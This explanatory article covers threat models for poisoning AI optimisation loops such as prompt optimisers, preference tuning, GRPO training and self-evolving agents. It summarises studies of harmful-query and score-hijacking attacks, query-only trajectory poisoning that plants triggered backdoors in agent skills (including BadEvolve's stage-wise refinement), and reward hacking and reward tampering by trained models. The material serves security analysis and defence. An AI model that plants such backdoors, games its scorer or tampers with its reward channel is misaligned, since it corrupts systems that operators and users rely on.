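# Threat models for attacks on AI optimisation loops: what an attacker can do with queries, feedback, the reward signal and knowledge of the scorer

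## How an optimisation loop works and where an outsider can reach it

An optimisation loop is a repeated cycle that improves an AI system without a person approving each change. The system answers queries, something scores the answers, and an update changes the system so that later answers score higher. AI developers use such loops to tune chatbots on people's ratings, to train models on mathematics and programming problems, and to refine the standing instructions of assistants already in use. The operator, who runs the loop, wants it to serve an objective such as helpful and lawful answers. An attacker who can alter what the loop learns from may be able to change the system to serve a different objective. Security researchers call this attack poisoning.

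### One cycle, step by step

A cycle has four steps. The system receives a query *x* and produces a response *y*. A scorer, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, gives the response a score *r*. An update rule then takes a batch of queries, responses and scores and changes the adjustable part of the system, written θ:

θ(next) = Update(θ(now), batch of (*x*, *y*, *r*))

Depending on the loop, θ is the system prompt (text instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or a library of stored skills. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, similarly divides training methods into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. The operator searches for the θ with the highest average score over the tasks that matter. The operator's goals influence that search only through *r*, so if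 the scores stop reflecting those goals, the update still follows the scores.

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant whose system prompt tells it to be helpful to customers. Overnight, the shop's software draws four queries from the day's traffic, about a late parcel, a return, a discount code and a damaged item. A judge model, a language model instructed to grade answers, gives the four replies 8, 3, 7 and 4 out of 10, an average of 5.5. It comments that the two weak replies left out the 30-day limit on refunds. A second language model reads the prompt, replies, scores and comments, then writes a new prompt that tells the assistant to state the deadline whenever a refund comes up. Using the new prompt, the assistant answers the same queries again and scores 8, 8, 7 and 6, an average of 7.25. Because the average rose, the software installs the new prompt, and the assistant uses it with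 every customer from the next morning.

Much of what shaped that prompt came from outside the shop. Customers wrote the queries, and they would also have supplied the scores if the shop had counted thumbs-up clicks instead of asking a judge. If the judge ran as a service on another company's servers, whoever controlled that service could change the scores. The shop might not notice the tampering. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that, to protect privacy, a vendor may see only the overall results of a run and never the individual customer requests.

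### Rewriting the prompt

The shop's loop uses prompt optimisation, in which a language model rewrites the instructions while the weights stay fixed. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) models this procedure on how neural networks learn. A network learns from gradients, numbers that show which way to move each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad uses written criticism instead. In the basic version, one call to a language model evaluates the response, a second explains how the response could improve, a third uses that criticism to work out how the prompt should change, and a fourth writes the new prompt.

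In one set of tests on reasoning tasks, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It used three training examples at a time for 12 rounds, and the software kept a new prompt only if it did better on a separate validation set. With 36 training examples in all, accuracy on an object-counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. When batches are this small, an attacker who writes one of the three queries supplies a third of the evidence behind that rewrite.

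In *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024) gave the optimiser both feedback and an execution trace, which records each step of the computation and its result. The feedback can be a number, an error message or a user's remark. The optimiser can rewrite program code as well as prompts.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added a pool of competing prompts. Each round picks one prompt from the pool, runs the system on a small batch, and collects a score and some text for each answer, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed grading criteria. A language model uses these to propose a revision, which joins the pool only if it scores higher than its parent on the same batch. GEPA then scores the revision on a larger set, and at the end returns the prompt with the best average on that set. The operator supplies the training set, the metric and the function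 that produces the text, and may add written explanations from human graders. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a method that trains the weights, by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer runs, so loops of this kind take relatively little compute. But the same metric decides which prompts enter the pool and which one is returned, so these checks filter out revisions that fail to raise the score but don't protect against a wrong score.

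### Learning from preferences

Preference tuning changes a model's weights using judgements of which answers are better. The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses for quality. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Most prompts came from customers trying the models in OpenAI's web interface, with a cap of 200 per user ID, and the 31,000 prompts used in the last stage came only from customers. An operator can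 repeat the ranking and reinforcement learning stages continuously, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, and this repetition makes the process a loop.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics behind the reward model. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ with a probability that depends on the two rewards:

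P(*y*₁ over *y*₂) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

When one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, people pick it about 73% of the time. Training fits the rewards to the recorded choices. The reinforcement stage then maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

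Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The adjustments are largest where the model currently ranks a pair the wrong way round. Developers often want to reuse public preference datasets for this, which means training on labels written by strangers. DPO becomes a loop only when the provider collects new judgements on the tuned model and trains again, rather than making a single pass over a fixed dataset.

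Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a mark of good or bad on each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed that this is enough to match or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Such marks are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons, and a thumbs-up button produces them. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe the resulting loop, in which a user chooses a prompt, the model samples a response, the user votes it up or down, and the provider periodically retrains on the accumulated votes. The user supplies *x* and *r*, but *y* always comes from the model, so an outsider who wants a particular response in the training data has to get the model to produce it.

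### Training on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming allow a different scorer, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives the principle: a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The update rule is often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward counts only in comparison with the rest of its group:

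advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the checker also passes one wrong answer, all five passing answers have an advantage of about +1.5, so the update reinforces the mistake as strongly as a real solution. Adding the same bonus to all 16 answers does not change their advantages. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with PPO because the advantages depend on comparing answers to the same prompt.

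DeepSeek used rule-based scoring for reasoning problems because it had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. For general requests, *DeepSeek-R1* also used a learned reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. The prompts came from open datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. The second stage of reinforcement learning used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. One training run can therefore contain several scorers, some easier to reach or fool than others.

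### Agents that write their own skills

A self-evolving agent can improve by learning reusable skills, without any change to its weights. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, a solver and an evolver, which both run on language models. The solver carries out a batch of tasks, leaving a record of what it did and whether it succeeded. The evolver reads the record, works out what led to success or failure, and writes the lessons into skills that the solver loads for the next batch. The tasks may come from user submissions or public sources, so an outsider can reach the loop through them even though the operator owns the evolver and the skills never leave the operator's machines.

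The table sets out who normally supplies each part of the four kinds of loop.

| Loop | Queries | Scores | Update rule | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | Operator's training set, sometimes customer traffic | Operator's metric or judge model, sometimes an outside service | A language model that rewrites the prompt | System prompt |
| Preference tuning | Users, paid labellers, public datasets | Paid labellers, end users or a judge model, often by way of a reward model | Operator's training code (PPO, DPO, KTO) | Weights |
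| Training on checkable tasks | Problem sets with known answers or tests | Answer checker or test program | Operator's training code (GRPO) | Weights |
| Self-evolving agents | Operator's tasks, user submissions, public sources | Record of whether each task succeeded | A language model that writes skills | Skill library |

The operator normally controls the update rule, and outside material enters the loop as queries and scores. In the two loops that train weights, the update is arithmetic and treats a sentence in a query like any other data. But in prompt optimisation and self-evolving agents, a language model reads the batch to decide what to change, so the wording of a query can sway the update directly. How much an attacker can achieve also depends on which parts of the loop they can change and what they know about the rest, and threat models classify attackers by these two factors.

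### Why an attack on the loop lasts

Most public discussion of attacks on language models is about those made while the model is in use. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Neither changes θ, so the effect normally ends with the conversation or task.

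An attack on the loop changes θ, and everyone who uses the system afterwards gets the changed version. Hilel and colleagues' central argument is that one user, with only prompts and votes, can persistently alter what a model tells all its other users. Lin and colleagues make the same point about agents, where a single corrupted skill can affect task after task with no further action by the attacker. Later cycles may also build on the change, since each update starts from the θ produced by the last one.

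The attacker gives up some control in return. Someone attempting a jailbreak sees at once whether it worked and can try again, whereas someone poisoning a loop has to wait for an update that mixes their material with everyone else's. They may be able to see the result only by using the product.

Repair depends on what the loop changed. A rewritten prompt or skill is text, so a person can read it and restore an older version. Nobody can read weights this way. The operator can restore an earlier copy, but first someone has to discover that the current one is bad. This is hardest with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger.

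### How researchers measure success

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. A system may already fail on some of those inputs before anyone attacks it, so Zhao and colleagues report the increase over a run of *T* update steps:

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR*ₜ*) − ASR₀, where *t* runs up to the last step *T*

If the ASR starts at 6% and the next four prompts score 9%, 21%, 15% and 12%, ΔASR is 15 percentage points, even though the last prompt is only 6 points worse than the first. ΔASR is negative when every later prompt is safer than the first. Zhao and colleagues use the maximum because there is no standard number of steps and an operator might stop at any of them. This is the cautious choice for a defender because it assumes the operator stops at the worst step. ΔASR therefore describes the worst later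 prompt in a run, which may not be the one an operator would deploy. The highest of many readings also picks up chance variation, so an increase of a few points from a single run is weak evidence.

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different papers are rarely comparable, because each attack has its own definition of success. Hilel and colleagues count multiple-choice questions on which the model gives the planted answer a higher probability than the true one, which is easier to achieve than getting the model to state the falsehood unprompted. For one of the attacks Lin and colleagues study, any wrong answer to a task containing the trigger counts as a success. If the test included tasks the agent already fails, an agent that normally solves 45% of the test tasks would show an ASR of 55% before any attack.

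## How to state what an attacker can do

A threat model is a written statement of what researchers or operators assume about an attacker. An attack success rate means little without one, because a loop that stays safe when customers submit harmful queries may still fail when someone edits the scores. For an optimisation loop, the statement needs to cover the attacker's goal, write access, knowledge, budget and timing.

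### The five parts

Attackers' goals differ in the damage they want and how precise it must be. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning attacks by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes availability attacks, which make a system useless to its ordinary users, from integrity attacks, which cause chosen failures while the system otherwise works normally. A rival who wants the online shop's assistant to annoy every customer has an availability goal. Getting the assistant to approve late refunds on one product is an integrity goal, and a fraudster who wants this needs the rest of the assistant to work well enough that nobody investigates. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), who introduced the FAIL model of attackers, measure such side effects by dividing the poisoned system's performance by the clean system's. If the loop's software installs a new prompt only when the average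 score rises, the attacker's change must also raise the score.

Write access is the ability to change something the loop consumes. Research on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, divides poisoning attacks by what the attacker changes. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes the category attached to a training example but not the example itself. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the example, and honest people or software assign the category. A score in a loop corresponds to the label, so rigging votes resembles a label-flip attack, and submitting odd queries resembles a clean-label attack. The comparison is imperfect because a classifier learns from the example the attacker wrote, whereas a loop learns from the system's answer to the attacker's query.

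Knowledge is what the attacker can observe. A white-box attacker knows a component's internals in full, a black-box attacker sees at most its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. An attacker may know one component of a loop completely and another not at all. For example, an operator might score answers with a reward model that anyone can download while keeping the system prompt secret. A threat model is therefore clearer if it states separately what the attacker knows about the system, the scorer and the update rule.

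The budget limits how many examples the attacker can poison, what share of the data those examples make up, or how many test queries the attacker can send. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They concluded that academic attacks often assume too large a share of the training data and too many queries. The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about loops that learn from chatbot users.

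A percentage can also mislead when a loop reuses the same data. Zhao and colleagues had 100 training queries and ran 50 steps with 10 queries each, so each query appeared about five times. In such a run, ten poisoned queries would be 10% of the dataset and would appear about 50 times in total, an average of once per batch.

Timing covers whether the attacker acts once or adapts as the loop runs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, similarly separates attackers who can query the target and adjust from those who can't. Those who can't must practise on a surrogate, their own approximation of the target. The survey covers only targets that stay the same during the attack, whereas in a loop the target changes, partly because of the attacker's earlier attempts. An attacker may also act at several stages of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in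 LLM Post-Training* (2026) models an attacker who plants the same trigger in the data for fine-tuning, preference tuning and the reward model.

For the shop, a full statement might describe an attacker who wants the assistant to promise refunds after the 30-day limit. They can submit 20 queries a day but cannot change the judge's scores. They know the assistant only through its replies, and they adjust their queries each morning based on how it behaves. If the shop gets 1,000 queries a day and draws four at random for each night's batch, at least one of the attacker's queries will be included about one night in 13, making up at least a quarter of that night's evidence.

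### A classification made for prompt optimisation

Zhao and colleagues classify attacks on loops that rewrite prompts by what the attacker can do, which channel the attacker changes and what the attacker needs to know. None of the attackers they consider can access the model's weights, its fine-tuning process or the optimiser's code.

Query manipulation adds or alters user queries and needs only black-box access. Feedback manipulation controls or replaces the numerical score, which requires influence over the reward model or the API (the online interface) that supplies it. The fake reward attack adds a fake score to the text of a query. It changes only the queries, but the attacker has to probe the system to find which queries draw harmful responses. In the main tests, feedback manipulation did far more damage than harmful queries alone, and the fake reward attack fell in between.

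The channel is the most useful part of this scheme. It places the fake reward attack under queries, where a defender would have to look for it, even though the attack works by confusing the optimiser about scores. The entries for required knowledge are less consistent. Influence over an API is a form of write access, and listing it doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the scorer. Someone could replace every score without understanding how the reward model works. Probing is a way to gain knowledge, in this case a list of queries that tend to draw harmful answers.

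The attacker in the feedback experiments also had more access than the classification implies. Zhao and colleagues assumed that this attacker had access to both the queries and the scores, and they used the same harmful queries as in the query experiments. Their comparison therefore measures how much control of the scores adds to control of the queries, not what control of the scores achieves when the queries have not been tampered with.

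### Older schemes

Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Capability covers the share of data the attacker can alter, whether they can change labels or examples, and how the victim trains the model. The victim may train it from scratch, fine-tune a downloaded model or outsource training to a company, which may itself be the attacker. Strategy is how the attacker constructs the poisoned data. Budget fits under capability, but the scheme has no separate category for an attacker who adapts between rounds.

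The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a broader taxonomy, AI 100-2, whose current edition dates from March 2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list four capabilities for attacks on generative AI:

- training data control, the power to insert or modify training examples
- query access, the power to send the model inputs and receive its outputs
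- resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model reads while in use
- model control, the power to change the model's parameters, for example through a public fine-tuning service

They also add a goal that suits chatbots, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's use.

NIST's list has no entry for control of the scores in an optimisation loop. An attacker who hijacks a scoring API would have to be classed as controlling training data, although they may never touch a query or a response. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put attacks on rewards in a separate category from attacks on what the system observes, what it does and the model itself. NIST's "query access" also differs from control of a loop's queries. Every chatbot user has query access, but their queries affect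 the loop only if the operator uses them in an update.

### Knowledge and write access are separate

The term "black-box" describes only what an attacker knows, though researchers often use it to describe any attacker who can only send queries. An attacker has "query control", which is a form of write access, when the loop learns from queries that the attacker wrote. Knowledge and write access are independent, and the table gives an example of every combination.

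| | Cannot add queries to the loop | Can add queries to the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | User of a chatbot whose provider never trains on chats | Customer of the shop |
| White-box | Researcher who has downloaded the model and the reward model | Contributor to a public set of prompts used to train an open model with a published reward model |

The older literature often fails to separate what an attacker can do from what the attacker knows. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) groups the attacker's actions and information together as capabilities. Grosse and colleagues define capabilities as what an attacker can alter, but also include observing the model's outputs. Suciu and colleagues separate actions from knowledge in their FAIL model, which has three dimensions of knowledge (the features a classifier uses, its algorithm and its training instances)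 and a fourth dimension, leverage, for the features an attacker can modify.

They also divide defences into secrecy, which hides information such as the reward model, and hardening, which limits what an attacker can do, for example by capping queries per account. Hiding the reward model does nothing against a customer whose attack works without knowledge of it.

An attacker with write access can also gain knowledge. In the threat model of *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the attacker runs a server that the model contacts during training. The attacker chooses the server's replies and can log the requests, which may reveal how the developer trains the model. A threat model should therefore include both what the attacker knows at the start and what they can learn during the attack.

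The term "black-box" also describes an attacker's knowledge only loosely. Suciu and colleagues found that one published black-box attacker knew all the features a classifier used, while another had only the raw data. Many black-box poisoning attacks rely on a surrogate model, and Cinà and colleagues point out that building one requires partial knowledge of the training data or the model under attack.

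### Why attackers do not form a single ranking

Attacker A is at least as strong as attacker B if A can change and observe everything B can, at least as often and for at least as long. A can then carry out any attack that B could.

Many pairs of attackers cannot be ranked this way. For example, suppose a customer can write queries but not change scores, while a hijacker can replace scores but not submit queries. The customer can ask about an obscure product that no honest customer mentions. The hijacker cannot make the loop learn about that product, because nobody else asks about it and so there is no answer to score. But the hijacker can mark down every refusal, which the customer cannot do. The sets {queries} and {scores} are both subsets of {queries, scores}, but neither is a subset of the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

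Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, built orderings of this kind for what attackers know about image classifiers. One source of information dominates another if an attacker can efficiently work out the second from the first. A classifier's scores for all categories dominate its predicted label because the label is the category with the highest score. When neither source dominates, they treat the two together as a separate source. Their orderings cover only knowledge, and adding write access creates more pairs that cannot be ranked, such as the shop's customer and an insider who has read the reward model's weights but can change nothing.

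The partial order determines which results carry over from one attacker to another. An attack that works for a weaker attacker also works for a stronger one, and a defence that holds against a stronger attacker also holds against a weaker one. If neither attacker is stronger than the other, results for one don't carry over to the other. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes how researchers apply the same reasoning to security protocols such as login systems. They test a protocol against many combinations of capabilities, including phishing and malware on the user's device, and sometimes find that neither of two protocols is better overall.

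Experiments are weaker than guarantees because they test particular attacks, and a stronger attacker may have a better attack that nobody has tried. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one query-only attack, run with a different scorer, reached a slightly higher peak than direct control of the scores. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers with less access. When they gave one older attack the same access as the new one, the claim that the new attack was better no longer held.

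### Five hard cases

Some realistic attackers fit none of the standard categories neatly. The table sets out what each can change.

| Attacker | Queries | Scores | Sees the response before scoring it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who rates their own chats | Their own | Their own chats | Yes |
| Paid annotator | None | Items assigned to them | Yes |
| Hijacker of a scoring API | None | Everything sent to the API | Yes |
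| Customer who writes the reward function | Usually all | All | No, the function is fixed in advance |
| Person who submits a task with its answer key | Their own | Their own tasks | No, the key is fixed in advance |

A user who rates their own chats has query control and feedback control, but only over a small part of the data. They can give each response only a thumbs up or down, and the operator may cap how many of their prompts it uses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

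A paid annotator judges answers to queries that someone else chose. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker with almost the same access, who can reverse labels in a fixed set of comparisons but cannot set rewards directly or add new comparisons. If 40 annotators share the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the labels. Annotators who also write sample answers, as at OpenAI, have more access than this.

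Someone who compromises a third-party scoring API controls every score it returns and can read whatever the operator sends it. Their knowledge of the scorer depends on how they got in. An intruder on the server may be able to copy the reward model, while someone who alters scores in transit may know nothing about the model.

The customer of a reinforcement-learning service writes the reward function and usually supplies the tasks, so they have complete control of the scores by design. They are an attacker if they use that control against the provider's objectives, for example by rewarding answers that the service's rules forbid. In NIST's terms, this is misuse enablement through model control. Writing a poor reward function for their own model is a mistake, not an attack. Cinà and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a company hired to train a model attacks its customer.

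A person who submits a task with its answer key controls both the query and which answers count as correct, because the checker compares responses with the key. This is true even if nobody tampers with the checker. As with votes, though, the model has to produce the false answer before it can be rewarded. Suppose the operator uses GRPO and samples 16 answers. If none matches a false key, all 16 score zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If two match, each gets an advantage of about +2.6, which strongly reinforces the false answer. A plausible error is therefore more useful to the attacker than an absurd one, because the model is more likely to produce it.

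### Attack and reward hacking

A loop can go wrong in the same ways without an attacker. Reward hacking requires only a gap in what the scorer measures. If the shop's judge gives long replies higher scores, the loop will settle on a prompt that makes the assistant ramble, even though every query is genuine and nobody has altered a score. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their taxonomy because they involve no adversary.

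Training on scores may encourage this behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers one model family.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect flaws in a scorer, so a flaw is not evidence of an attacker. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives a definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that when the range of possible behaviour is rich enough, no useful substitute meets this standard unless it is equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this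 result and adds that, under a mild condition, a useful substitute that is not equivalent to the true reward does exist when there are only finitely many possible behaviours.

The vocabulary can confuse an outside attacker with the system being trained. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "adversarial" for a system that actively exploits the gap between the score and the real objective, such as an agent that reads the test program's source code to find the expected outputs, even though no outsider is involved. In reward tampering, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) mentions as a related problem, the agent being trained manipulates the reward channel itself, so it has the same write access as an outsider who hijacks a scoring API.

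An outsider can also exploit a flaw on purpose. Someone who notices that the shop's judge favours long replies might submit queries that invite long, misleading ones. This attack combines query control with knowledge of the scorer. Repairing the judge would stop both the attack and the ordinary rambling, but blocking the outsider would stop only the attack.

To tell how much an attacker contributed, the operator can rerun the loop with the same scorer and honest inputs. If the failure appears again, the flaw was enough to cause it. ΔASR cannot separate the attacker's effect from the flaw's, because it compares later prompts with the starting prompt and so includes any harm the loop would have done without the attacker.

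## Control of the queries alone

At this access level, the attacker chooses some of the loop's inputs but cannot directly change anything else, including the system's responses, their scores and the update rule. Customers of the online shop have this access, and so does anyone who can submit tasks to an agent that learns from its work. A bad response should get a low score, and the update should then move the system away from it. In experiments, this protected the system only against behaviour that the score penalised.

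### Harmful queries in a prompt optimiser

Zhao and colleagues tested the simplest version of the attack, in which the attacker sends harmful requests, hoping the loop learns to comply. They used TextGrad to have GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, rewrite its own system prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse. They randomly assigned 100 requests to the loop and kept 300 for measuring the ASR. Each run began with a one-line prompt telling the model to be helpful and lasted 50 steps of 10 queries each. A public reward model scored the replies, by default for helpfulness. A separate classifier, combined with fixed rules, labelled test replies as harmful or harmless.

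Zhao and colleagues then repeated the run with two other scores, keeping the harmful queries. They ran each condition once.

| Score that the loop tried to raise | ASR at the start | Highest ASR afterwards | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (default) | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Helpfulness, from a reward model that leaves harm to a second model | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |

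(Rounding explains the small mismatch in the last row.)

With the default score, an attacker who wrote every query made the system slightly safer. Immediately after the first batch of harmful requests, GPT-4.1 rewrote the prompt to put safety first and refuse such requests, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. With the other two scores, the same kind of queries roughly tripled the attack success rate.

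The fall of 2 points is only about six of the 300 test requests. The rises of 16 and 18 points are about 50 requests each, too many to be explained by the choice of test requests, but a single run cannot show how much the outcome varies between runs. Zhao and colleagues also report that the ASR rose on 49% of steps with the default score and 59% with correctness. This adds little, since 49 coin flips would produce at least 59% heads about one time in eight.

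The main results also include no run that paired the two weaker scores with ordinary queries, so some of the rise might have happened without an attacker. The requests were stock examples not designed to influence an optimiser, so the result for the default score is little evidence of what a more skilled attacker could do.

### Why the operator's choice of score matters so much

The loop learns from the situations that queries present, and what it learns in each one depends on the score. Suppose the shop's software is choosing between a strict prompt, which tells the assistant to enforce the 30-day limit on refunds, and a generous one, which tells it to promise refunds to anyone who asks. On ordinary questions, the strict prompt averages 7.2 out of 10 and the generous one 7.0. The judge measures only customer satisfaction, so when a customer asks for a late refund, it gives 2 to a polite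 refusal and 9 to a promise of a refund.

With no late-refund queries, the strict prompt wins. If such queries make up a share *p* of the batch, the generous prompt's lead is:

lead = 7*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*)

The lead becomes positive once *p* passes about 2.8%, so an attacker needs only 3 queries in 100 to change the winner. If the judge also checked replies against the refund policy and scored the promise 2 and the refusal 8, the same queries would increase the strict prompt's lead. The result of the attack therefore depends on which judge the operator chooses.

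The default score in the experiments came from a reward model in Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. It rates replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the five qualities that people rated in a public dataset. Safety is not one of them, but *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced the dataset, found that reward models trained on it also did well on safety tests, perhaps because people associate helpful answers with safe ones. If so, refusing a harmful request could raise the "helpfulness" score, which would explain why the optimiser learned to refuse.

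The second score came from PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, which was designed to remove this association. In the method described in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators compare two answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat the two questions as independent. When someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. The reward model learns the helpfulness ranking, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model* learns the harmlessness ranking, and training uses both. Zhao and colleagues used the reward model without the cost model, so the rise of 16 points shows the effect of using only half of a two-part metric.

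The result for correctness is harder to explain, because that score came from the same reward model as the default. *HelpSteer2* reports a correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness ratings in the training data, yet the two scores produced ΔASRs 20 points apart. They may diverge on harmful requests, which were not a focus of the dataset, since accurate instructions for something dangerous are still accurate. Chance differences between two single runs could also account for part of the gap.

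### Tasks that teach an agent a hidden rule

An attacker who controls only the queries can do more against a self-evolving agent, because the evolver writes skills from the record of what the agent did. A query that gets the agent to do something odd can therefore lead to a permanent instruction. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) uses this to plant a backdoor. The attacker can submit queries and read the replies, like any user, but cannot see or edit the skills, the task records or the evolver.

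Each attack query contained a normal task, the trigger, and invented examples of earlier work marked as accepted or rejected. The examples implied that the agent should perform an extra action whenever the trigger is present. The query also included a request for the agent to state this rule before starting. The agent wrote the rule into its record and followed it, and the evolver found the same pattern in one task after another. The attacker also submitted clean tasks, so that the record showed when to leave the action out.

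In the main test, half of the 40 records in a batch contained the trigger. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the underlying model, the agent later completed the task correctly and performed the extra action on 45.6% of triggered tasks in SkillOpt and 51.1% in Trace2Skill, two published systems for evolving skills. Writing the rule directly into the skill file gave 51.7%, so access to the file would have gained the attacker little. These rates are close to the highest possible, because the agent solved only about half of the triggered tasks. In a separate series of tests on SkillOpt, 5 attack records out of 40 gave a success rate of 39.4%. The backdoor also persisted through up to five further updates on clean tasks, and the success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%.

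Luo and colleagues used one fixed recipe for every agent. BadEvolve, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, adjusts the poisoned tasks to the system under attack. It divides the path from a poisoned task to a successful attack into four stages:

- Induction: the evolver writes the malicious rule into a skill.
- Activation: the agent loads that skill when a later task contains the trigger.
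- Following: the agent does what the rule says.
- Effect: the rule produces the outcome the attacker wants.

An attack that fails at any stage fails completely, so the overall success rate is roughly the product of the four pass rates:

ASR ≈ P(written) × P(loaded, if written) × P(followed, if loaded) × P(effective, if followed)

The attacker first refines the attack on a surrogate agent, using what is in effect a prompt optimisation loop. In each of five rounds, a language model reads the four pass rates and the surrogate's records, identifies the weakest stage and revises the instruction that all the poisoned tasks share. BadEvolve keeps a revision only if it improves overall success or gets the attack further through the stages, and it records rejected revisions so that the model does not repeat them.

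In one case, the agent always loaded and followed the rule once it was in a skill, but the evolver added the rule to a skill in only 40% of rehearsals because the rule did not seem to affect whether answers were correct. Presenting the rule as an ordinary step in solving the task raised that share to 80% and the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 79.5%. For comparison, Lin and colleagues built a simpler optimiser that received the overall ASR and the records but no breakdown by stage. It misidentified the causes of failure and did worse on average than the fixed recipe.

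### How well the optimised attack works

Lin and colleagues tested BadEvolve on four skill-evolution systems and three benchmarks, covering spreadsheets, questions about tables and questions about financial documents. The agents ran on the Kimi K2.5 model. The attacker added 20 tasks to 40 or 50 clean ones to make the agent perform an extra action while still answering correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 79.6% over the 12 combinations of system and benchmark, compared with 37.6% for Luo and colleagues' recipe and 27.8% for the simpler optimiser. Accuracy on clean tasks fell by 1.1 percentage points on average, too little for most operators to notice.

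These averages probably combine complete successes with complete failures. Each covers three runs, and many are close to 33%, 67% or 100%. On table questions with SkillOpt, for example, BadEvolve scored 66.7%, which is what two perfect runs and one total failure would give. This makes sense because in any one run the evolver either writes the rule down or doesn't.

The size of BadEvolve's lead is also uncertain, because two teams got very different results with the fixed recipe. On spreadsheet tasks with Kimi K2.5, Luo and colleagues reported success rates of 65.0% with Trace2Skill and 51.7% with SkillOpt, while Lin and colleagues reported 27.0% and 97.3%. The teams used different mixtures of tasks and different definitions of success, but the definitions cannot explain why Luo and colleagues got the higher figure for Trace2Skill, because theirs was stricter.

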